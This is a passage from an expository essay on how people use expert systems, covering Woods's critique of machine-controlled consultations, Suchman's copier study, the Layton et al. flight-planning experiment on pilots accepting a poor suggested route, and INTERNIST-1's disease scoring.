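The unsatisfactory sessions closely resemble a consultation with an expert system, and Woods emphasizes the similarity. But his summary omits the number of sessions and how Alty and Coombs decided which had gone well. The clients in the successful sessions were also experienced, which allows another explanation. They may have got better advice because they could describe their problems well, and the adviser may have shared control because they could take some of it. If so, a program that handed control to a beginner might achieve very little.

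In *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982) analyzed transcripts of a radio show on which callers asked an expert about their finances. They described each exchange by what the participants wanted and how they tried to get it, and found that the conversations were best understood as negotiations. A MYCIN consultation has little room for negotiation. Pollack and colleagues concluded that expert systems must let users direct the dialogue, and must consider users' goals and expectations when interpreting what they type and when replying.

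Finin and colleagues (1986), in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, give examples of what people do before they take advice responsibly:

- They ask for clarification. A house buyer hears that the contract should have an engineering inspection clause and asks what that is.
- They check that they have understood. A caller with money to reinvest restates the advice in his own words, and the expert confirms it.
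- They ask for a justification. A taxpayer who has been told to file as single objects that he is married, and learns that he was not married during the tax year in question.
- They change the problem. Someone asks what would happen if he postponed his wedding until January 1.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands partly addressed the third of these by showing rules. The last is the hardest for a program that runs through fixed questions, and it is what the technician with the rag around his pump shaft needed. Finin and colleagues add that many users lack a well-formed problem or an accurate idea of what the system can do. Some misunderstanding is therefore inevitable, and the conversation has to include ways to repair it.

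These studies are good evidence about how people seek advice when they can talk freely, but weaker evidence about results. Pollack and colleagues do not report whether the callers who negotiated most ended up with better investments, and a person can argue an adviser out of good advice as well as bad. A caller to a radio show is also free to ignore the advice, unlike a technician whose employer expects him to use the program.

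### Was acceptance a separate problem?

Builders of medical systems knew that physicians were not using their programs. They usually treated accuracy and acceptance as separate problems. Woods attributes this position to Shortliffe's 1982 article, subtitled "Good advice is not enough", and quotes a 1983 paper in which Langlotz and Shortliffe write that excellent decisions do not guarantee that users will accept them. One remedy they proposed was to add other useful functions to the same computer, such as data entry forms and standard reports, so that physicians would have a reason to turn it on. *The Problem of Evaluation* takes much the same view of rejection.

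Woods replied that users very often reject a program because of how it divides the work, for example by giving the machine control of the session, and that extra features would not fix this. He was especially struck by a 1983 proposal from Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber to let physicians report any facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. Under that proposal, the technician could enter the rag, but the program would ignore it and still diagnose a seized motor.

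Shortliffe's argument has some force, because a physician with ten minutes per patient may reject a fifty-question consultation for being slow, and faster data entry would help without changing who decides. Builders were also right that accuracy alone would not attract users. But Woods has the stronger argument about what acceptance is supposed to achieve. A user who accepts all of the machine's advice can only match its performance, so a fully successful effort to increase acceptance could remove the benefit of having a person there.

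Langlotz and Shortliffe's paper described adapting ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment adviser, to comment on the physician's own plan. Woods cites it, along with ATTENDING, which did the same for anesthesia plans, as an example of more useful advice.

### When the machine is much better than its user

The arithmetic that supports Woods can also be used against him. Suppose the machine in the first illustration is 95% accurate instead of 80%, and the user still accepts 90% of its right answers and solves half of the cases he rejects. Even if he caught every one of the machine's errors, the pair would score only about 93%. Once the machine is more than roughly 91% accurate, the pair will always do worse than the machine alone. To help, this user would have to overrule the machine much less often. If he accepted 99% of its right answers, he would need to catch only about a fifth of its errors to match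 its 95%.

In such a case the best arrangement may be a user who nearly always defers, or no user at all. Woods accepts that an automated decision system can be a sensible choice in a dangerous environment, and that having a machine duplicate a person's work may help when people are inconsistent or forgetful. But he thinks designers are almost always wrong to assume that the user is incompetent. He regards person and machine as partial experts whose knowledge overlaps, so he considers what each knows rather than which has the higher score. This reply is fair when the person can recognize the machine's errors. If the machine's remaining 5% of errors are mostly cases like the rag, the technician can catch nearly all of them at a glance and leave the other 95% of cases alone. If they are subtle cases that he would also get wrong, his presence adds little. A designer cannot tell from the machine's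 average accuracy which of these situations applies.

Later experiments have tested how people filter answers from a machine that is better than they are. Bartlett and McCarley ran three, with about 110 participants recruited at an Australian university. Each participant judged whether images of random dots, split 52 to 48 between two colors, were mostly orange or mostly blue. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and they were told its accuracy in the instructions. The aid's judgment appeared before the image, and participants learned after every trial whether they were correct.

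Averaged over the two colors, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they could have reached 93% by copying it. Their sensitivity was also lower than if they had left the decision to the better of the two, person or aid, although in the third experiment the difference narrowly missed the threshold that Bartlett and McCarley had set for a credible effect. Someone who followed the contingent criterion model perfectly would have beaten the aid, so people had something to contribute. Participants leaned toward the aid's judgment, but not nearly enough, even in the third experiment, when Bartlett and McCarley added points for correct answers.

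*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people that varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people had most to gain from the aid. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people combined their judgments with a machine's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

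These results support Woods's prediction that a pair can do worse than the machine alone. They give less support to his remedy, because the participants would have been more accurate if they had given up more control. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, which is close to what Woods recommended, but people who saw this did no better than those who saw only "orange" or "blue". However, a number alone gives people little evidence to work with, and the aid offered no reasons or chance to ask questions.

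The dot task also leaves out most of what worried Woods. Participants did not have to define a problem, gather data or answer to anyone for mistakes, and they knew nothing about the images that could explain why the aid had failed. Roth, Bennett and Woods tested the argument on technicians, who did have such knowledge.

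## Technicians observed using a troubleshooting expert system

Roth and colleagues published their study in 1987 in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, with the word "intelligent" in quotation marks in the title. Technicians can see, hear and touch the equipment, so they may notice when an expert system goes wrong, and an observer can watch how they respond.

In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, a keynote address to cognitive scientists, Woods (1994) cited the 1987 study and other work for the general point that "intelligent" machines create joint cognitive systems. The address gives no session counts or success rates from the study, so it cannot support an estimate of how often technicians failed.

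### Passive and active use

A technician can use a consultation program passively or actively. A passive user answers the program's questions and acts on the result, the data-gatherer role that Woods had warned about. An active user also judges whether the program's approach is sensible, redirects it if not, and supplies knowledge it lacks.

Another invented session with the four-rule pump program can illustrate the difference. The coupling between the motor and the pump has broken, so the motor runs but the pump shaft does not turn and no water comes out. None of the four rules covers couplings.

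| Program's question | State of the equipment | Technician's answer | Program's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the panel lamp lit? | The lamp is lit | Yes | None yet |
| Is the fuse intact? | The fuse is intact | Yes | The motor has power (0.9) |
| Is the motor turning? | The motor is turning inside its casing, but the pump shaft is still | No | The motor has seized (0.72) |
| Is the motor casing hot? | The casing is cool | No | No further evidence |

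The technician's third answer rests on a misunderstanding. He calls the whole unit "the motor" and looks at the only moving part he can see, the shaft, but the rule's author meant only the electric motor. The program's later steps follow correctly from the wrong answer. It skips its question about outlet pressure, which matters only if the motor is turning, and prints that the motor has seized. A passive user fits a new motor and still gets no water. If he runs the program again and reads the question the same way, it will print the same diagnosis.

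An active user can notice the mistake at the fourth question. When he puts his hand on the casing to check for heat, he feels it vibrating. He types WHY, and the program displays rule 4, which treats a hot casing as evidence of a seized motor. The vibration means that the motor is running, not seized, so he goes back and changes his third answer to yes. The program then prompts him for the outlet pressure. He enters that it is low, and the program prints that the impeller is worn (0.7).

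This diagnosis is also wrong. The technician has put the program back on its intended path, but that path does not lead to the coupling. To find the fault, he has to reason that if the motor turns and the shaft does not, something between them has broken.

The technician needed only a sign that conflicted with the program's conclusion to notice the trouble. Redirecting the program was harder, because he had to work out which answer had led to the wrong conclusion, and the program had to accept a change. To supply the missing knowledge, he had to understand how the pump works, and by then he had made the diagnosis himself. The program still helped a little, since its question about heat prompted him to touch the casing.

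Passive use is sometimes the better choice. If the rules cover the fault and the questions are clear, a passive technician gets the right answer quickly, and challenging every question would only waste time. But the technician cannot tell at the start whether the fault is of this kind.

A program's design also affects how much users can redirect it. Jones, Bamford and colleagues (1989), in *Maintainer's Associate Training Instructional Environment*, tried to turn an expert system for repairing an F-111 aircraft's electronic test station into a teaching program. They found it "inarticulate", meaning that it could not explain its actions in a way that would help someone learn. They replaced it with a program built around a simulation of the equipment, which worked for any equipment that could be drawn as a network of one-way links without loops. Students could choose any test point, so they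 could test a suspected component immediately instead of waiting for the program to prompt them. The freedom to choose tests is useful, but the program was designed for a classroom and provides little evidence of what technicians would do with that freedom during a repair.

According to the same report by Jones and colleagues, heavy reliance on automatic test equipment at the expense of trained people caused problems when the equipment could not test as much as planners had expected. Too few trained people were available to make up the difference. The report gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. An employer who expects technicians only to answer a program's questions may hire and train them accordingly, and then have nobody who can find a fault such as the broken coupling.

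### The copier that guessed its user's plan

The pump program went wrong because it accepted a mistaken answer. Xerox built a machine that monitored its user directly and found that this was no safer.

Xerox had a commercial reason to make its copiers easier to use. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains that customers who could work only three or four functions would find the same few on a competitor's machine. Xerox tried more detailed instructions, but these could overwhelm people, and someone reportedly proposed a second set to explain the first. The company then turned to "expert help systems", which were meant to let the copier and its user communicate.

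Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied one of these systems in a 1985 report and a 1987 book. A summary of her work, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions*, describes videotapes of people using the system for the first time. The copier inferred the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then interpreted her next actions as if she were following that plan.

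An invented example shows how this could go wrong. A woman wants five copies of each page of a magazine article. She sets the number to five, lays the first page on the glass and presses the start button. The copier infers that she is copying a single sheet. When the five copies are finished, she opens the lid to turn the page. The copier detects only that the lid has opened, so it registers that she has removed her sheet and finished the job. It resets the number of copies to one and displays the first instruction for a new job, "Select the number of copies".

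She has already selected five, so she takes the message as a general reminder and presses the start button again. She ends up with five copies of the first page and one of every other page. A person standing beside her would have seen the magazine.

The trouble arose because the system used a guess about her purpose to interpret an action that had more than one possible meaning. The copier's sensors were working perfectly, and she did nothing unreasonable. Suchman explains the real system's trouble in much the same way in an interview remark reproduced in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*. She says the system had too little access to what people were doing to follow them just by assuming that they were carrying out a plan.

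More sensors would solve some of these problems. A camera over the glass could distinguish a magazine from a sheet of paper, and a sensor on the pump shaft could have shown that the shaft wasn't turning while the motor ran. But someone has to anticipate which facts will matter before installing the sensor. Suchman's objection extends beyond missing data to what a plan can do.

Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will also be looking at it. Similarly, a plan or an instruction is useful only if the person following it can connect it to the circumstances at hand. For example, "Is the motor turning?" is a good question for someone who knows which part its author meant, but neither the wording nor a rule that uses the answer identifies that part for someone who doesn't.

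In this comparison, an active user treats the program's line of questioning as a map that may be out of date, and keeps looking at the pump. A passive user follows the questions and looks at the pump only when the program asks him to. Suchman's argument allows that plans can be useful and that machines can sometimes recognize them. If a copier had only one function, for example, guessing the user's plan would be easy. The argument is strongest where people have many possible purposes and the machine can detect only a few of their actions.

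### How people miss a misunderstanding

People are good at making sense of replies, which can make it harder for them to notice that a machine has misunderstood. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students discussed their personal problems with someone they believed to be a counselor in another room. They could ask only yes-or-no questions, and the supposed counselor answered at random.

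The students found advice in the answers anyway. One asked whether he should come to school every evening to study, received a "no", and reported that the counselor had told him not to. When an answer seemed to contradict an earlier one, some students supposed that the counselor had learned more and changed his mind. Others thought he had a deeper purpose, or reinterpreted what he had said before.

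Suchman thinks these results help explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. Much of the conversation's apparent intelligence came from the person's efforts to interpret it.

The same habit could keep a technician following a bad diagnosis. If the program asks about heat when he expected a question about the shaft, he may assume that its rules connect the two in some way he does not know. This is a reasonable assumption about an expert system. MYCIN's questions seemed to jump between hypotheses even when it was working as intended, so an odd question was weak evidence of a fault. Unlike Garfinkel's students, a technician will eventually learn from the pump whether the advice was right, but he may have paid for an unneeded motor by then.

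People talking to each other have earlier chances to catch such mistakes. Suchman takes an example from the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in which a lecturer sees wrinkled brows and goes over a point again. She emphasizes that people in a conversation decide as they go who will speak and what about, and that they have ordinary ways of finding and repairing misunderstandings. A colleague who asked over the telephone whether the motor was turning might hear the technician hesitate, or hear the motor. Suchman treats communication with a machine as an extreme case in which most of these resources are missing.

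Woods found related problems with more automated equipment in cockpits and operating rooms. People most often asked what the automated system was doing, why, what it would do next, and how it had got into its present mode. He cites studies in aviation and medicine as evidence that poor feedback from such systems contributed to people being surprised by what they did. An operator who notices a strange reading may therefore have to consider whether it comes from a fault in the equipment or from something the automation has done. Woods observed that people in several settings first checked what others had been doing to the process.

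But people adapt to clumsy tools. Woods reports that they keep changing both the tools and their own ways of working, and often use machines in ways the designers did not intend. A technician who has replaced a good motor may learn to check the coupling before he starts the program. The first-time users in Suchman's videotapes had not had time to learn such habits, so her study is better evidence of how misunderstandings begin than of how often experienced users would have them.

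### Judging what the sessions show

A close record of a session can show where a diagnosis went wrong. In the pump example, a test that scored only the final answer would record a wrong diagnosis, and the builders might then change the rule about seized motors. With a record of the questions and answers, they would trace the error to the word "motor". Observation is much better than a score for finding such problems, and a single session can be enough to reveal one worth fixing.

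Woods quotes Edwin Hutchins, who studied teams navigating ships, as arguing that researchers have to understand the details of a particular field to find regularities that hold beyond it. In this case, the confusion over the motor is specific to the pump, but any consultation program that depends entirely on typed answers will share this program's inability to check them against the equipment.

Observing only technicians who use the program cannot show whether they would do better without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make the right repair in 12 of 20 sessions. That is a good result if similar technicians working alone would repair 8 of the same faults, but a bad one if they would repair 16. Sessions with one expert system also cannot establish how often users of other systems would run into trouble.

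Comparing active with passive users does not fully make up for the missing unaided group, because experienced technicians are probably more likely both to question the program and to find the fault. The invented figures below describe 40 sessions in which active use makes no difference.

| Technicians | Active sessions | Successful | Passive sessions | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 16 | 12 (75%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
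| Beginners | 4 | 1 (25%) | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Total | 20 | 13 (65%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |

Experienced technicians succeed three times as often as beginners whichever way they use the program, and they account for most of the active sessions. This is why the success rate in the bottom row is nearly twice as high for active use. Telling beginners to be more active would not help here, because they might question the program more often but would still lack the knowledge to correct it.

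The opposite bias is also possible. A technician has nothing to redirect when the program is doing well, so even a very capable one may look passive. Active sessions would then include more of the difficult faults, which would make active use look less helpful than it is. Comparing technicians of similar experience on the same faults can reduce both biases, although years of experience are only a rough measure of how well someone understands a pump.

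Deciding which sessions were active requires judgment. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) warn in *Behind Human Error* that knowing how an incident ended biases people's views of the decisions that led to it. An observer may see a technician's pause before the fourth answer as confusion if they know the technician replaced the wrong part, or as careful thought if they know the repair succeeded. One remedy is to have someone classify each session from a recording that stops before the outcome.

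Woods and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers' goals influence what they see. Woods had already published his case against machine-controlled consultations when the 1987 study appeared, so it would be good to have evidence from investigators with other expectations as well. His earlier position is not a reason to dismiss the observations, because a researcher who expects users to have trouble may recognize it sooner, and other people can check a recorded sequence of questions and answers.

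An experimenter could identify the cause of success more easily by assigning technicians at random to different ways of working. One group could use a program that only asks questions. A second could use a program with the same rules that also accepts corrections and lets the user choose tests. A third would work unaided. All three would receive the same faults, including some that the rules did not cover. Better results in the second group would be evidence that the way of working made the difference, because skilled technicians would be equally likely to end up in any group. The experimenter could also decide in advance which cases the program would get wrong, and measure how often technicians followed its wrong advice.

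## Experiments in which the computer's advice was wrong

In an experiment reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots used a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The experimenters included one case because they knew the program would propose a poor route.

Crews often have to change their flight plan after takeoff because a storm has moved, an airport has closed or a passenger has fallen ill. They work out the change with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. The new route should be safe without wasting much fuel or time, and choosing it depends on a weather forecast that may be wrong.

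The program ran on a Macintosh with two color monitors. One displayed a map with the aircraft, up to four possible routes, and the weather, either current or as forecast for an hour later. The other listed the turbulence, fuel use and arrival time for each route. According to Smith, Layton and McCoy, in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, the design grew out of a study of five airline crews in a simulator. The experiment compared three versions:

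- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- The constraints version added a route finder. The pilot could set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer would find the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a new route as soon as the case began. It assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation. The instructions said that he could accept this route, keep the original one or develop his own.

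Layton and colleagues assigned ten pilots at random to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

### The route between two storms

In the third case, the pilot is two minutes into a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms are scattered over a large area ahead. Their tops range from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest is directly on the planned route. The aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet, so the pilot has to fly around that storm.

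The program treated the forecast as certain when it searched for a route. It looked for the shortest path that avoided all predicted turbulence and precipitation, and found one to the east that passed between two large, severe storms. The forecast map showed a gap between them, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two might have merged. The pilots knew how volatile such storms are, but the program had no way to take this into account.

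The program also proposed a better route, west of the storms, if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version's stricter setting looks more cautious, but it produced the more dangerous route.

One of the ten pilots using the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three using the constraints version and four using the automatic version.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group, so at least three of the four who accepted the computer's suggestion had also worked out an alternative. Several in the automatic group produced the western route themselves but rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They had no other route in mind, so they took the eastern route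 the computer had already suggested. They examined that route less critically and showed no sign of considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

Layton and colleagues compare this with elimination by aspects, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person using it drops an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the others. This saves effort but favors whichever option is left at the end, which here was the computer's.

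Having to draw the route did not guarantee that a pilot would choose a good one. The pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route used the same strategy without any suggestion from the computer. He picked one navigation point at a time, avoiding the storms nearest to him, until he was heading for the gap. He too said afterward that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot in that group flew all the way around the east side of the weather, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

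Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is accurate, but the counts were four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. The chi-square test they used in other cases gives a probability of about 0.30 here, so differences this large would appear in about three experiments in ten even if the versions had no effect. The automatic and constraints groups differed by only one pilot, so this case alone provides very little evidence about whether an unrequested suggestion is worse than a requested one.

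### Flights on which the suggestion helped

The other three cases provide stronger evidence that suggestions affect what pilots choose, and in one of them the effect was clearly good.

| Case | Computer's route | Sketching, of 10 | Constraints, of 10 | Automatic, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Close to the north side of the storm (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm (best) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
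| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two storms (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm (debatable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The last three columns give the number of pilots who chose the computer's route or one like it. The sketching group never saw a suggestion, so its column gives an idea of how often pilots would have chosen such a route anyway.

In the second case, a solid line of thunderstorms lies across the route. The storm at the southern end looks smaller, which makes going south tempting, but there are headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Going south took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one in the constraints group and none in the automatic group, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.044). Three of the sketching pilots never opened the map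 of winds. A pilot who was given a suggested route could overlook the winds and still take the better route.

The sketching pilots had also compared routes the most. Eight worked out both a northern and a southern route in detail, compared with five in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. In the third case, the automatic group explored the most and also chose the poor route most often. Counting the alternatives people examine could therefore badly mislead a designer about how well they are choosing.

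All 30 pilots went north in the first case. Eighteen of the 20 who had a route finder took the computer's path close to the storm, while six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed farther away. Layton and colleagues consider both choices reasonable. Two of the sketching pilots wasted fuel by leaving the original route too late. The best place to turn off was hard to find by hand because there were so many possible points.

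The fourth case had no agreed answer. A single thunderstorm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast, and the computer proposed passing north of it. That saved 368 pounds of fuel, about 2%, and three minutes compared with going south, but it broke a common rule among pilots of passing upwind of a storm. A third of the pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel and time. The automatic group went north slightly more often than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Recommending one route in a case like this also means choosing how much risk to accept, and experienced pilots disagree about that.

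### How a suggestion changed the check

Layton and colleagues thought that overreliance on the computer was too shallow an explanation of these results to help a designer, because it leaves out what the pilots stopped doing. They drew a more specific explanation from the first case.

A pilot who drew his own route around the north side of that storm eventually had to choose between turning southeast toward his destination and continuing east for a while. He enlarged the map to click on the next point, and could then see that an early turn would pass close to the storm's forecast position. At this stage, several pilots wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north, and then took the wider path.

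The pilots who took the computer's route never had to make that choice, because the computer had already chosen every leg. They saw the finished route on a map of the whole country, checked the fuel and arrival time, and concluded that it looked fine. They could have enlarged the map and asked the same question about the forecast as the sketching pilots, who had asked it because they were choosing a leg.

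This account fits what the pilots did and said, but Layton and colleagues did not test it separately. They could have shown another group finished routes on the enlarged map. If those pilots had also started to doubt the forecast, the view of the storm would have been the important factor, and a better display alone might fix the problem. If they had not, choosing would have mattered more.

The experimenters had missed this effect when they planned the study. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to the first case. They concluded that general predictions are not enough, and that designers need to work out in detail how people will behave in each scenario and then test with real users.

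The effect undermines the common precaution of keeping a person "in the loop", which Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, describe as the typical "safety valve" for a program that may fail. The person applies his own expertise to the program's proposal before anything happens. Their paper covers the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers whom Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) had put through an identical experiment, described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith et al. conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation influences both how he assesses the situation and how he compares the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push him toward a poor decision.

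Suppose a designer expects the program to propose a poor route on 10 flights in every 1,000. He knows that only one pilot in ten chooses such a route when working alone, so he assumes that nine in ten will reject it when the program proposes it, and that pilots will accept one poor route per 1,000 flights. If they respond as the automatic group did, they will accept four. He wrongly assumed that seeing the program's proposal would not affect a pilot's judgment.

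Sorkin and Woods had allowed for a person and a machine watching partly correlated sources of information. In the flight planner, the correlation came partly from the computer's suggestion, which affected what the pilots looked at and asked. The designers' early slides on the program included a quotation from a 1987 paper by Lehner and Zirk, which found that cooperation improves more when the user and the expert system solve problems in less similar ways. A pilot who starts from the computer's route is likely to solve the problem more like the computer does.

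The same influence is useful when the computer is right, as it was about the northern route in the second case. A designer who weakens it to protect people from bad suggestions will also lose some of the benefit of good ones, unless the design helps people tell them apart.

### Four sources of brittleness

The flight planner's poor route was an example of brittleness. Smith et al. name four ways brittleness can arise, and the four-rule pump program provides simple examples of three of them.

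**The designer does not anticipate a situation.** The rag around the pump shaft and the broken coupling are both examples. The designer cannot warn users about specific gaps like these because he does not know they exist.

Designers sometimes knowingly simplify a task because a full model may cost too much, take too long or be beyond the available technology. The flight planner's treatment of forecasts seems to be an example. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' analysis of flight planning lists uncertainty about the weather as part of a full description of the problem, but the program's search for routes left it out. Designers can at least tell users about such simplifications.

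The designer does not foresee how the program will behave. Suppose a blocked pipe beyond the pump is stopping the water. The technician reports that the motor is turning, the outlet pressure is normal and the casing is hot. Rule 1 fails because the motor is turning, and rule 3 fails because the pressure is not low. Under rule 4, a hot casing is evidence of a seized motor, so the program prints that the motor has seized (0.5), even though the technician has reported that it is turning. Rule 4 looked sensible by itself, but its author never considered what would happen when it was the only rule left.

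**The programmer makes an error in implementing the design.** If someone leaves "not" out of rule 1 while typing it in, the program will conclude that a motor has seized whenever it has power and is turning.

A technician would probably catch the last two at once, because the program's conclusion contradicts something he has just seen. The forecast problem was much harder to catch because the eastern route looked clear on the map. A pilot could find the weakness only by asking how the weather might differ from the map. Smith et al. are concerned mainly with cases like this, in which the advice is wrong but nothing on the display makes it look wrong.

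### What the designers proposed

Despite these results, Layton and colleagues did not recommend removing the route finder. They thought pilots needed help searching so many possible routes, and the pilots liked the program. They also rejected the rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved, since one pilot had found the poor eastern route on his own.

They proposed having the computer display the best route on each side of a storm. The pilot would then have to choose between them, and might look at the weather more closely. They also suggested that the program could issue a warning, or withhold a suggestion, when a route passed too close to a developing storm. They acknowledged that both ideas have weaknesses. People may fixate on the two routes and miss a better third one, or fail to notice that both are poor. A warning depends on the designer having predicted the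 kind of mistake people will make.

Early designs for the program included a monitor that would look for clearly questionable plans. Other researchers later tested this form of critiquing in controlled experiments.

### How far the results extend

Only one of the four cases had a poor suggestion, and the experimenters chose it. The program's mistake was subtle and potentially dangerous. Pilots would presumably have rejected a route through the middle of a storm much more often, and they might have accepted an only slightly inefficient route even more often than the eastern one. The 40% acceptance rate therefore applies to one particular mistake and comes from ten people.

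The order of the cases may also have mattered. Before the third case, pilots in the automatic group had seen two sound suggestions and no bad ones, which could have made them more trusting. Because every pilot had the cases in the same order, the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the weather. The problem could be worse in an airline, where a poor suggestion might follow hundreds of good ones. But a pilot who used the program for months might learn that it relied too heavily on forecasts, which the participants had little chance to discover in ninety minutes of training.

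The pilots also worked alone and had no aircraft or passengers to worry about. On an airline flight, the other pilot or the dispatcher might question the route. Layton and colleagues suggest using this as a safeguard, for example by having the crew review a path the dispatcher proposes. But if both start from the same computer suggestion, the second review may not be independent either.

The experiments also don't estimate how often the program would give bad advice in service, which an airline would need to know to decide whether to use automatic suggestions. For a rough calculation from the pilots' results, suppose that every flight resembles either the second case or the third. In the second case, four in ten sketching pilots lost about eight minutes and no pilot in the automatic group did, so automatic suggestions save an average of 3.2 minutes. In the third, automatic suggestions raise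 the share of pilots who choose the gap between the storms from 10% to 40%.

| Flights like the third case, per 1,000 | Time saved on the other flights | Additional flights through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 hours | 0.3 |
| 10 | 53 hours | 3 |
| 100 | 48 hours | 30 |

The time saved barely changes from row to row, while the number of additional dangerous flights rises a hundredfold. An airline might accept the first row, particularly if it could train its crews to watch for this kind of mistake, but no airline would accept the last. To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone would have to run the program on the weather from many ordinary flights and have experienced pilots judge the routes without knowing who or what produced them, much as the specialists judged MYCIN's prescriptions.

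## Why medical diagnostic programs abandoned the Greek Oracle model

A physician who consulted INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, had to work for an hour or more to get an answer. Its builders at the University of Pittsburgh eventually abandoned the Greek Oracle model, in which a program takes in a case and pronounces a diagnosis, mostly for practical reasons.

Jack Myers, who had chaired the university's department of medicine, supplied the medical knowledge, and Harry Pople the computer science. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, Miller (2010) recalls that their first version reasoned from the causes of disease. They dropped it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Myers then suggested listing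 the findings that occur in each disease and weighing them.

### How INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases

By the time Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) published *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, the program had profiles of more than 500 diseases. A profile lists symptoms, signs, laboratory results and facts from the patient's history, each with two numbers:

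- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests this disease. A 5 means that the finding proves it.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 5 means essentially always.

Each finding also has an import from 1 to 5, which measures how important it is to explain the finding and is the same for every disease. Physicians can easily disregard a finding with an import of 1, but the final diagnosis has to account for one with an import of 5.

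The table applies six lines from the real profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, to an invented patient. The finding in the last row is not in the profile, and its import of 3 is assumed.

| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | In this patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 | Present | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | 2 | 4 | Present | +10 |
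| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | Present | +4 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 | Present | +1 |
| Loss of appetite | 0 | 4 | Absent | −15 |
| Mallory bodies (clumps of protein) in a liver biopsy | 3 | 3 | Not known | 0 |
| Swollen knee | – | – | Present | −10 |

The program needed two numbers because a symptom can be common in a disease without being strong evidence for it. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but so do patients with many other diseases, so the program gave fever only one point as evidence for alcoholic hepatitis.

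A finding that is present adds 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points to a disease's score as the finding's evoking strength rises from 0 to 5. An expected finding that is absent subtracts 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points, depending on its frequency. A finding that the disease cannot explain subtracts 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on its import. A disease also gets bonus points if the program has already diagnosed another disease that tends to lead to it.

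This patient's total for alcoholic hepatitis is 0, which does not count against the disease because only its lead over competing diseases matters. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Viral hepatitis is therefore a competitor if it explains only the jaundice and fever, but gout is not a competitor if it explains the knee finding, because the patient may have both gout and alcoholic hepatitis.

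The program settled on a disease when that disease had no competitors or led the nearest one by 90 points, slightly more than the value of a finding that proves a diagnosis. Otherwise it asked questions. If the leading disease was 46 to 89 points ahead, the program asked about findings that would confirm it. If five or more diseases were close behind, it asked about findings that most patients with those diseases would have, so that a few negative answers could eliminate some of them. After settling on a disease, the program set aside the findings it explained and started again on the rest.

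### The 1982 test

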